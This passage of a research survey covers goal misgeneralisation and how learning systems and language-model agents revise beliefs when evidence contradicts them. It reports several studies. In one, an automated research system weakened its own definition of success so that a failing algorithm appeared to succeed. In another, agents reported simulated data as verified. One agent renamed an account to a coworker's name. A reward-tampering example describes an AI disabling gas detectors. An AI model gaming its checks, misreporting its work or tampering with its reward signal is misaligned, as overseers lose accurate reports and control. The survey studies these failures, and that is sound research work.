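Mutual information works better here than a count of disagreements. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Two identical heads share one bit of information. Two heads that always give opposite answers may be using the same feature, and they also share one bit because each answer determines the other. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background share no information, so the penalty pushes the heads towards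 different features.

DivDis then collects labels for the photographs where the heads differ most, and keeps the head whose predictions match the most labels. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

In one test, Lee and colleagues used training photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and land birds over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to pick the better network raised the ensemble's score only to 36.0 per cent, because both networks had learned much the same thing. On images of tumours from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis scored 90.4 per cent and the best of five other methods scored 86.7 per cent.

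DivDis did less well on photographs of celebrities. When the researchers could tune each method with labels that identified the difficult groups, DivDis reached 55.0 per cent on the hardest group and the best rival reached 81.1. Without those labels, the rival fell to 40.6 per cent and DivDis stayed at 55.0. DivDis also depends on unlabelled data in which the features do not always occur together. If all the new cows stood on grass as well, the images would give the two heads no basis for making different predictions.

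### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

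In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Some researchers consider this potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because the agent applies its skills to the wrong goal.

In another test, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It picked the gem 89 per cent of the time. The goal in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward alone could not determine which choice was right.

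More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents were far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. But designers can use this remedy only if they think to vary the coin's position and can still supply the reward when they do.

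Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the problem without giving the agent rewards in the new levels. They used ACE, an algorithm for concept extrapolation that belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. The procedure had five steps:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It moved through 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward.
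3. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin.
4. A person could look at one high-scoring image for each goal and choose between them.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen goal as its reward.

The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. A "prudent" version of ACE pursued the average of the two goals without having a human choose between them. The baseline only moved or jumped to the right.

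| Agent | Found the coin (%) | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50 | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42 | 9.92 |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70 | 16.20 |

The baseline matters because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. The standard agent's small lead over the baseline probably came from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to collect it.

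Armstrong and colleagues say that their agent used no new reward information. That is true of the prudent version, but in the best version a person told the agent which reward was correct. An agent can learn from unlabelled levels that two goals differ, but not which one the designers meant. The best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. It is unclear how many of those levels were simply too difficult, because the researchers did not test an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward. They also give only one score per agent, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs.

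A *Fortune* article, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023), made the result sound more automatic by describing ACE as testing for itself which goal best fits the new data. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with half of the 50 examples, and that the company wanted a system that finds the right goal the first time it encounters unfamiliar data. These are the company's claims about a proprietary algorithm. The paper does not explain how ACE arrives at its two candidates, so other researchers could not reproduce the method from it.

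### Teaching a robot the missing feature

In CoinRun, some of the agent's images showed the coin, so ACE could build the right goal from what the agent already saw. A robot with a short list of hand-built features may have no way to express the right goal. The robot arm with the coffee cup could detect this problem because its confidence was low when none of its features explained a person's push. It could then only ignore the push or ask for help.

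Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the person teach the missing feature. Suppose she pushes the arm away from a laptop and the robot has no feature for distance from laptops. The robot asks for several "feature traces". For each one, she places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until the distance seems safe. A small neural network $\phi$ learns to score positions so that the score falls along each trace. It treats the order of positions as slightly noisy evidence:

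$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}},$$

where $s\succ s'$ means that the feature is stronger at $s$ than at $s'$. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it could not explain, and uses it to set the weight. Then it plans a new path.

Each trace provides many comparisons, because every position on it ranks above every later one. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, and another 90 pairs train the network to score all the starting points alike and all the end points alike.

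Bobu and colleagues compared the method with one that learns the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. They used a real seven-jointed arm and three tasks, each with one feature missing. The new method learned a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data ($p<0.0001$), even though the demonstrations contained more positions than the traces. It also produced better paths.

Twelve novices then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features had more error than an expert's, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.096$). Both were far better than an untrained network. Rewards built on the novices' features beat those learned from expert demonstrations, though an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

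Eleven of the twelve participants were men, all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In real use, the person has to work out what the robot is missing and may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. The new feature can also break down. Accidental correlations between the arm's positions and orientations made it difficult to train on both together, so the researchers trained each feature on only one or the other.

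*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the idea by letting people teach features one at a time before the robot learns how to combine them, without waiting for a failed correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds traces in which objects move, so a person might teach the same feature by moving the laptop.

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but its teacher neglected it in the demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If a person always keeps the cup within two degrees of upright but passes the laptop at anything from 10 to 60 centimetres, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. The demonstrations fit both explanations, so the robot says that it is uncertain about distance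 to the laptop and asks for demonstrations that take that distance into account. In simulation and on a real arm, the robot recovered the intended reward significantly better with these requests than with random requests or simply more data.

Merker and colleagues first narrow the list of features by having a language model judge which are relevant. Because their method looks for high variation, it could miss a feature that never varied, such as the coin's position in CoinRun.

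### Objections to Armstrong's approach

A critic of Armstrong's 2020 proposal argued that it merges two different problems. If a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs sees a white cat, the input is out of distribution, but the classifier has not revised its model. The critic wanted to keep "splintering" for changes that a system makes to its own features. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one problem might work for the other. The critic answered that designers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by controlling or monitoring the environment, but have to change the learning system itself to prevent harmful revisions. The two largely agreed about what to do once a goal has become ambiguous, although Armstrong was mainly interested in remedies that a system could apply without someone switching it off.

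The CoinRun agent had not revised its concepts; it failed because the coin moved. ACE's result is therefore evidence about unfamiliar conditions, but it provides little evidence about a system that replaces one theory of the world with another.

The same critic warned that no measure of uncertainty will catch every dangerous situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree and only one part of handling such situations. Armstrong thus accepts that some will go undetected, so a system would still need safeguards that work when detection fails.

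The critic also proposed avoiding the problem by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, which every later version of the model must keep. The reward would then always have a definite value, but that value might be wrong. In one of Armstrong's examples, detectors around the world measure the concentration of a gas, and an AI earns more reward as the readings fall. It could clean the air or tamper with the detectors, and it has an incentive to do whichever is easier. Likewise, if the delivery robot earned its reward from a scan of the parcel in the lobby, it would earn reward for parcels that thieves then took.

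A more sympathetic reader doubted that an advanced system could ask the right question. A person could compare two pictures in CoinRun, and the robot arm could refer to the laptop by name. A more capable system might find that two concepts no longer coincide when people have no name or picture for either. It could work out how to explain the choice, but only if it were already motivated to find out what people meant, so the question would no longer be an independent check on that part of its motivation.

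## What language-model agents do with evidence against their beliefs

Unlike the robot arm with its short list of features, a language-model agent can put almost any hypothesis into words, but it can still fail to use the evidence it collects.

Suppose a language-model agent dispatches the delivery company's robots, and one of them sends back a photograph of an empty riverbank where the map shows a footbridge. The agent may fail to notice the conflict and send the next robot to the footbridge without mentioning the photograph. It may notice but fail to revise the map, writing that the bridge seems to be missing and then sending the next robot there anyway. Or it may correct the map but fail to repair the damage, forgetting the customers it has already promised a nine o'clock delivery. Better detection of such conflicts would help an agent that overlooks the photograph, but not one that has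 already described it.

Researchers can see only what an agent writes and does, so "noticing" here means that the agent's output mentions the evidence.

### Evidence that agents never use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify unknown metal ions by adding reagents to a limited sample. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. They ran each model with two scaffolds (the software that prompts the model, runs its tools and returns the results).

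The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of traces, the written records of runs, in two passes. It first marked steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. It then linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicts, to form a graph of each trace. The researchers counted how many graphs contained certain patterns.

Suppose an agent guesses that a solution contains silver, adds chloride, and sees no white precipitate. If it then abandons that guess, the graph shows a revision after a refutation. If it still reports silver and never mentions the result, the graph shows ignored evidence.

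| Pattern | Share of traces (%) |
|---|---|
| Never updates a belief | 71 |
| Ignores evidence it gathered | 68 |
| States a hypothesis without testing it | 53 |
| Revises a belief after a refutation | 26 |
| Tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7 |

These figures are percentages of traces, so a long run with a single overlooked result still counts as one in which the agent ignored evidence. They also include runs in which nothing contradicted the agent and it had no reason to revise its beliefs, so the 26 per cent does not mean that agents clung to refuted beliefs in the other 74 per cent. Agents ignored evidence most often in procedural tasks, where an unused result may do little harm (82 per cent of traces, compared with 60 per cent in hypothesis-driven tasks).

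The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 traces, the labelling model agreed with people 95.7 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 92.6 per cent of the time. However, 25 traces is a small sample, and the labelling model was also one of the three models under test.

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what determines whether an agent succeeds. They estimated each model's reasoning ability from separate questions and fitted a statistical model to the task results. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variance that the statistical model explained, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning.

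This conclusion is too broad. The percentages measure task success, not the use of evidence, and the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls. Neither required the agent to record and revise its hypotheses, so we can infer little from the 1.5 per cent about protocols that do.

Another of their experiments, which started agents partway through an earlier successful run, supports the conclusion better. In procedural tasks, one or two steps from the earlier run were enough to improve on the usual success rate. In identifying ions or molecules, agents improved only when the earlier run had one or two steps left, so a good start did not lead them to reason well afterwards.

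In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched 95 failed runs for evidence that contradicted an agent's error. Most of the runs were by teams of agents answering questions that required research. In 68 runs (72 per cent), such evidence appeared before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run, so there was usually time to recover.

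The runs came from two public collections. Wang and colleagues excluded seven very long records, then had Claude annotate a pilot set of 20 runs of varied length and further batches until their budget ran out, at 96 of 203 runs. One of the 96 turned out to have a correct answer. Nobody measured Claude's agreement with human annotators on the same questions. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59 per cent of those Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mark. The two can differ because an error can begin before the decisive step.

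A more important limitation is that the study included only failed runs. Suppose 100 runs contain contradicting evidence and agents act on it in 60. If 55 of those 60 runs succeed and the other 40 all fail, a researcher who studies only failures sees 45 runs, and agents acted on the evidence in 5 of them. That is 11 per cent, close to the study's 10 per cent, even though agents acted on the evidence in most of the 100 runs. The study therefore shows that failed runs often contained a warning, but not how often agents ignore warnings in general.

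Some agents may also have had no chance to respond. In about 16 of the runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, describe an automated research system in which some agents run experiments and others check the work. A trained robot policy never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet the system recorded every one as a normal completion. Agents also accepted videos of grippers closing on empty air as valid results. Sun and colleagues call this anomaly blindness and believe only a human scientist can currently catch it.

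That seems too pessimistic in the case of the 1,280 attempts. A program that raised an alarm at zero contacts would have caught the fault, provided that someone had thought to count them. The report shows that these failures happen but gives no rates for them.

### Noticing without revising

In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent had to verify a list of gyms. It noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

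More often, an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had led to the failed one. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. No response completely removed the error, and only four removed part of it. When a plan had led to a loop, the new plan typically relied on the same false belief, so the loop returned in another form. Similarly, a dispatcher that still believes in the footbridge might send a second robot, then a lighter one, then try again at noon, even though all these plans need the bridge.

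Agents can also revise the wrong thing. When an algorithm kept failing in Agon, the system sometimes weakened the definition of success, which in one case raised the success rate from zero to 100 per cent. In another project, a programming error had inverted the reward, so a search procedure expanded its worst option at every step. When asked about the poor results, the system attributed them to the procedure's normal tendency to explore, without having looked at the reward values.

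An agent also made the opposite mistake. A reviewing agent that had read only a paper's abstract wrongly claimed that the paper conflicted with a research idea, and the agent responsible for the idea changed it without checking. Simply making agents more willing to revise their ideas would therefore make some of their mistakes worse.

None of these cases shows what the same agent would have done with different evidence. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by editing the data behind 18 multiple-choice biology questions. The data recorded how active each gene was in individual cells. One question asked which of four genes "was used to identify endothelial cells" (the cells that line blood vessels) in human tendon. The correct answer was PECAM1.

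For each question the researchers prepared edited copies of the data:

- In a harmless copy, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples.
- In a withdrawn copy, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, here by deleting PECAM1.
- In a reversed copy, they made the data support another option, here by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7.

The researchers used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. Harmless edits changed the Claude agents' answers no more often than a simple rerun did. When they deleted PECAM1, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

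Zhang and Li summarise an agent's behaviour with a measure they call evidence-grounded accuracy:

$$\text{EGA}=P\big(a=c\ \text{ and }\ (a_{w}\neq a\ \text{ or flag})\ \text{ and }\ a_{r}=c'\big).$$

Here $a$, $a_w$ and $a_r$ are the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, $c$ is the benchmark's correct answer, and $c'$ is the answer that the reversed data support. "Flag" means that the agent said the withdrawn data could not support an answer. The results, in per cent, were:

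| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA. Part of its EGA lead came from changing its answer after data was withdrawn, without saying that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to flag the missing data explicitly, every agent scored between 17 and 28 per cent.

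The multiple-choice format explains some of the failure to revise. On withdrawn data, the Claude agents still earned 77 per cent of the available credit for the original answer. When they could also answer "the provided data are insufficient", they did so in 57 per cent of those runs and never on intact data, and the credit fell to 31 per cent. The option helped much less with reversed data, where credit for the original answer fell from 30 to 21 per cent.

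### When prior knowledge outweighs the evidence

An agent might ignore reversed data because it cannot analyse them, or because it already has an answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions and replaced every gene name with an arbitrary code, in both the data and the text. The figures are percentages for the three Claude models together:

| | Real names | Codes |
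|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Correct with data | 94 | 91 |
| Followed reversed data | 58 | 93 |
| EGA | 39 | 69 |

A model that has learned that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells can answer from memory or from the data, and the two answers disagree once the researchers reverse the data. Replacing the real names with codes left the agents almost unable to answer from memory but barely affected their ability to answer from the data. The agents could therefore analyse the reversed data even with real names, but they often gave the remembered answer instead.

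It is less clear that they were wrong to do so. In one reversed file, Sonnet 5 found that the gene RHO was most active in the eye's cone cells, although biologists know it as a rod-cell gene. The model concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. This diagnosis was correct, because the researchers had moved the values. Mislabelled files are surely more common than errors in such well-established biology, and a careful scientist might have given the same answer. The question about tendon cells also asks which marker "was used", and editing the file does not change which marker the original scientists used.

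Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept its original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. They add that agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only 67 per cent of the time. The failure to mention a conflict is the more worrying finding, because an agent that distrusts its data should say so, so that someone can check the file.

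In the puzzle game Baba Is You, an agent has no such reason for distrust. The rules are sentences made of blocks on the board, and the player changes them by pushing the blocks. "WALL IS STOP" makes walls solid, while "WALL IS YOU" gives the player control of the walls. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, used the game to test whether language models follow rules that contradict what the words usually suggest. In the preprint of January 2026, Xu and colleagues reported the following success rates, in per cent:

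| | Familiar rules | Contradictory rules | Rules change during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves | 57.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program | 68.9 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, choosing moves | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| People | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

Sonnet solved 26 of the 45 levels in the first group and 6 of the 45 in the second, while people solved 43 and 37. The current rules were always visible on the board, so the models did not have to discover them.

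A model that loses a level with odd rules may have applied the familiar rule, or it may have found the level harder to plan. The researchers therefore also measured how much more probability a model gave to the move that fits the current rule than to the move that fits the familiar one. For Llama-3-70B, the difference was −0.18 when the prompt stated the rule in ordinary language and +0.29 when it stated the rule as code. One explanation is that the word "wall" carries its usual associations, while a line of code that assigns a property to a variable carries fewer.

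Xu and colleagues also argue that larger models can be worse at this, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama favoured familiar moves more than the 8-billion-parameter version. In actual play, however, larger models did not do worse in every family. When the models reasoned in writing first, Qwen2.5-72B solved 20 per cent of the contradictory levels, compared with 7 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version.

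### Why scores and judges reward the old answer

A benchmark compares each answer with a fixed key. After Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, the key still listed PECAM1 as the correct answer. An agent that answered PAX7, based on the swapped data, scored zero, while an agent that ignored the data got full marks.

The researchers compared pairs of runs on reversed data, one that followed the evidence and one that did not, and measured how often the benchmark scored the first higher, counting ties as half. The benchmark scored 0.11 on this measure, whereas an evaluator that ignored the difference would score 0.5 and a good one close to 1.

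Language models that judged the whole record of a run did no better, at 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They could read the agent's analysis, but their instructions included the original key and did not mention that the data might have changed. When the researchers told the judges that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's analysis had to support its answer, the scores rose to 0.83 and 0.73. The judges had therefore been able to recognise unsupported answers but had followed the key.

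In ordinary use nobody reverses the data and the answer key is usually right, so a high score can come from either analysis or memory. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every original question correctly but had the lowest EGA of the five models. A laboratory that chose an agent by its benchmark score would therefore have picked one of the two models least responsive to evidence.

### Revising without repairing the damage

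Correcting a belief does not undo what an agent did while holding it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors commonly spread when one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. If the first agent later corrects its own notes, the second still has the false version.

Engineers often deal with errors by restoring a system to a saved earlier state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they judged that the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again. They based these judgements on records of the runs and did not rerun the agents.

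Restoring an agent also does not undo its effects on the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe a run from another collection, set in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never discovered its mistake, but if it had, it would still have needed to restore the account's name and explain the stray message. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which restored agents could repeat actions they had already completed, including payments.

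There is very little evidence about how often agents repair the effects of actions they based on false beliefs. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, and the biology questions and Baba Is You levels also left the agents nothing to repair. A test would have to let an agent cause a lasting effect, show it that the belief behind the action was false, and then check whether it revised the belief and repaired the effect.

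### Results on newer models

The Baba Is You scores are the most likely to be out of date. In a July 2026 company blog post, *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Migdał and Grabowski report that both models solved all eight introductory levels of the original game and 13 of the 14 levels in the next stage. A year earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 had finished only the first level.

This test differed in that the newer models could try moves, undo them and start again, with effectively no time limit in the second stage. The game's designer also did not build those levels to make each rule conflict with its familiar meaning. The models recognised the game from the board and remembered some of its mechanics, although an audit of winning runs found no sign that memorised solutions explained the results. The post therefore shows that the strongest models can work with changing rules when they are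 free to experiment, but not whether familiar meanings still mislead them on a first attempt. A person playing the second stage for the first time was about four times as fast as Fable 5 and solved the level that neither model solved.

Weaker models still relied too much on memory. Gemini 3.5 Flash got stuck on one level, misidentified it as another called "Prison", applied that level's solution, and failed.

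The percentages from Ríos-García and colleagues may not carry over either, since the three models they tested are no longer among the strongest. Wang and colleagues' counts also describe older agents, because the public collections they used date from 2025. The pattern may persist even if the numbers change. In Ríos-García and colleagues' comparison, the stronger models gathered more evidence and carried out procedures more accurately, but the structure of their reasoning was much the same, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

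The reversed-evidence results are the most current, because four of the five models in that study came out in 2026, but they rest on only 18 questions from one field. The 95 per cent interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed data is 39 to 80 per cent. The most accurate models had low EGA, which suggests that greater knowledge could make this failure worse, since a model that remembers more answers has less need of the data. With so few agents, however, the inverse relationship between accuracy and EGA was not statistically significant.

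## Training language models to revise their beliefs

Developers have tried to make language-model agents respond better to evidence against their beliefs by changing the instructions and software around a model, and more recently by training the model itself.

### Asking a model to check its answer

The simplest method is a prompt that asks the model to review its answer and correct any mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models could not improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), which reviews several such experiments, adds that the revised answers were often worse than the originals.

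Simple arithmetic shows how checking can do harm. If a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)f-ps.$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, then checks them and fixes 5 of the 20 wrong ones but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, it ends with 77 right, even though it fixed a quarter of its errors and spoiled only a tenth of its correct answers. Better models have less to gain from checking because they have fewer errors to fix. At 95 per cent accuracy, checking helps only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

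Much of the difficulty lay in finding the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models could repair an error once someone told them where it was. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that telling a model only that its answer might be wrong lowered its performance.

Outside feedback is more useful when it carries information, such as the output of a program or the result of a calculation. These findings also predate reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length.

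### Monitors around an unchanged model

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) describes SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a design with a monitor that decides when a quick answer needs more work. A fast solver proposes an answer and reports its confidence. The monitor accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake. Otherwise, it estimates whether a slower solver would improve the answer enough to justify the extra computation.

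This works only if low confidence is a good sign of error. The monitor would accept any mistake the model makes consistently and confidently.

A newer version checks the answers themselves. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* on repairing programs and on colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. A small language model proposes an answer, and the monitor checks it by running the program on hidden tests or looking for connected points with the same colour. The monitor reports any faults to the small model, which tries again up to a fixed number of times. If the small model still fails, the monitor calls a reasoning model.

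The combined system coloured 42 per cent of the 25-point graphs, while the reasoning model on its own coloured 2 per cent. The combined system also repaired 70 per cent of the Python programs, compared with 37 per cent for the reasoning model. But the reasoning model had no test results to work from when used on its own, so the comparison mostly shows the value of a reliable checker.

When the monitor called the reasoning model, the earlier failed attempts helped it repair programs but made it worse at colouring graphs. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt is useful when the error is local, as most bugs are, and distracting when the whole solution may have to change.

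A separate monitor has practical advantages. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Brodsky cites IBM researcher Francesca Rossi, who argues that operators can change the monitor's rules and audit its decisions without retraining the language model. However, many of an agent's beliefs have no checker. For example, a dispatcher that wrongly believes a footbridge exists has no hidden tests to run.

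### Rewarding a better second answer

In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which uses RL to train a model over several attempts at the same problem. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this and later methods and concludes that RL makes self-correction usable, whereas supervised training on examples does not. This is probably because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes under RL, while a fixed set of examples contains mistakes it may no longer make.

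A model's final score can rise without the model becoming better at revising, because its first attempts may have improved. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then to improve that code. Both the first and second versions improved during training.

Training can also discourage needless changes. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) pairs a model's different answers to the same question and treats one as a revision of the other. Pairs that go from wrong to right or stay right count as good examples, and pairs that go from right to wrong count as bad ones.

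In all this work, the problem stays the same between attempts, so the model learns to correct its own errors. An agent in a changing world has a different task, because its belief may have been right until the world changed.

### Three questions for a training study

Three questions help to judge whether an experiment has trained a model to revise its beliefs:

1. Did the researchers compare the trained model with an untrained one, and with one trained in another way? Otherwise a gain may come from extra practice at the task, as may have happened in Singh and colleagues' study.
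2. Was the change of a kind absent from training? If not, the model may have learned a response to that particular change.
3. Did the researchers measure needless revision? A model that abandons its belief at every setback will look excellent in a test where the belief is always wrong.

### A key that stops working

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch in a puzzle world where the right belief can be calculated exactly.

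In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works 80 per cent of the time and the hammer never works. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the same response, "nothing", whether or not the lock has changed.

If $\nu$ is the share of chests that have changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures of the key is

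$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^{k}}.$$

For a lock that has changed in 5 per cent of games, this gives:

| Failures of the key | Lock has changed (%) | Key would work next (%) | Hammer would work next (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 63 | 21 |
| 2 | 57 | 35 | 57 |
| 3 | 87 | 11 | 87 |

With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if $\pi>0.8(1-\pi)$, which means $\pi$ is above about 0.44. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

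The models were trained on nine million games played by a program that switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. They copied this behaviour closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two.

The researchers then trained the models with RL, rewarding them for leaving the room within four to seven moves. Training lowered the hammer's share of choices after one failure from 22 to 10 per cent, and raised its share after two failures from 56 to 77 per cent. Both changes were towards the better choice, although one might have expected RL to make the models more stubborn, since the key earned most of the rewards.

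RL improved the models' decisions but made their probabilities less accurate as beliefs. With one attempt left after two failures, a player who picks the hammer 56 per cent of the time succeeds in 47 per cent of games. The success rate rises to 52 per cent if the player picks it 77 per cent of the time, and to 57 per cent if the player always picks it. But the chance that the lock has changed is 57 per cent however often the player picks the hammer, so a designer who read the trained model's 77 per cent as its confidence that the lock had changed would be misled.

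This experiment does well on two of the three questions. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared each trained model with its untrained version at the same points in the same games, and with the calculated best choice. They also measured needless switching after a single failure, which fell by more than half.

However, the training games had included both kinds of lock, and each puzzle offered only one other tool. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can switch between known alternatives, but not whether it would form a new explanation, such as that someone has bolted the chest from inside. The models were also tiny. Most had 10.7 million parameters, the largest had 85 million, and their language had 108 words.

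### When the right action is rare

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model already tries. To study this limit, the researchers made early switching rarer in the training games by having a second program play most of them. That program switched only after four failures, which was too late to help.

When the games showed the switch from the key to the hammer in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 models learned it through RL with small groups of attempts. When the games showed it in at most 1 of every 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs succeeded. RL instead reduced the models' already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The key kept earning rewards, while the models almost never tried the hammer.

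Success depends on groups because of how the RL method, GRPO, works. The model makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and training reinforces each attempt according to its reward minus the group's average. If one of four attempts wins, the average is 0.25, so the winner gets +0.75 and each loser gets −0.25. If all four fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing. A second winner that also uses the hammer adds little, because the first already reinforces using it.

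Let $q_i$ be the chance that a single attempt at puzzle $i$ switches at the right moment and wins, and let $N$ be the size of each group. If each puzzle appears once, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D=\sum_i\big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big].$$

The researchers could estimate this before RL began. Across 400 runs, the probability of learning to switch closely followed

$$P=1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D}\big).$$

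About 10 expected successful groups gave a one in ten chance of learning, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave nine in ten.

To see the effect of group size, suppose a model makes the standard 102,400 attempts, 5 per cent of the locks have changed, and each attempt at a changed lock has a 1 per cent chance of a winning switch. The formulas then give:

| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed lock | Winning switches | Groups with at least one | Chance of learning (%) |
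|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 51 | 50 | 69 |
| 16 | 320 | 51 | 48 | 66 |
| 64 | 80 | 51 | 38 | 53 |
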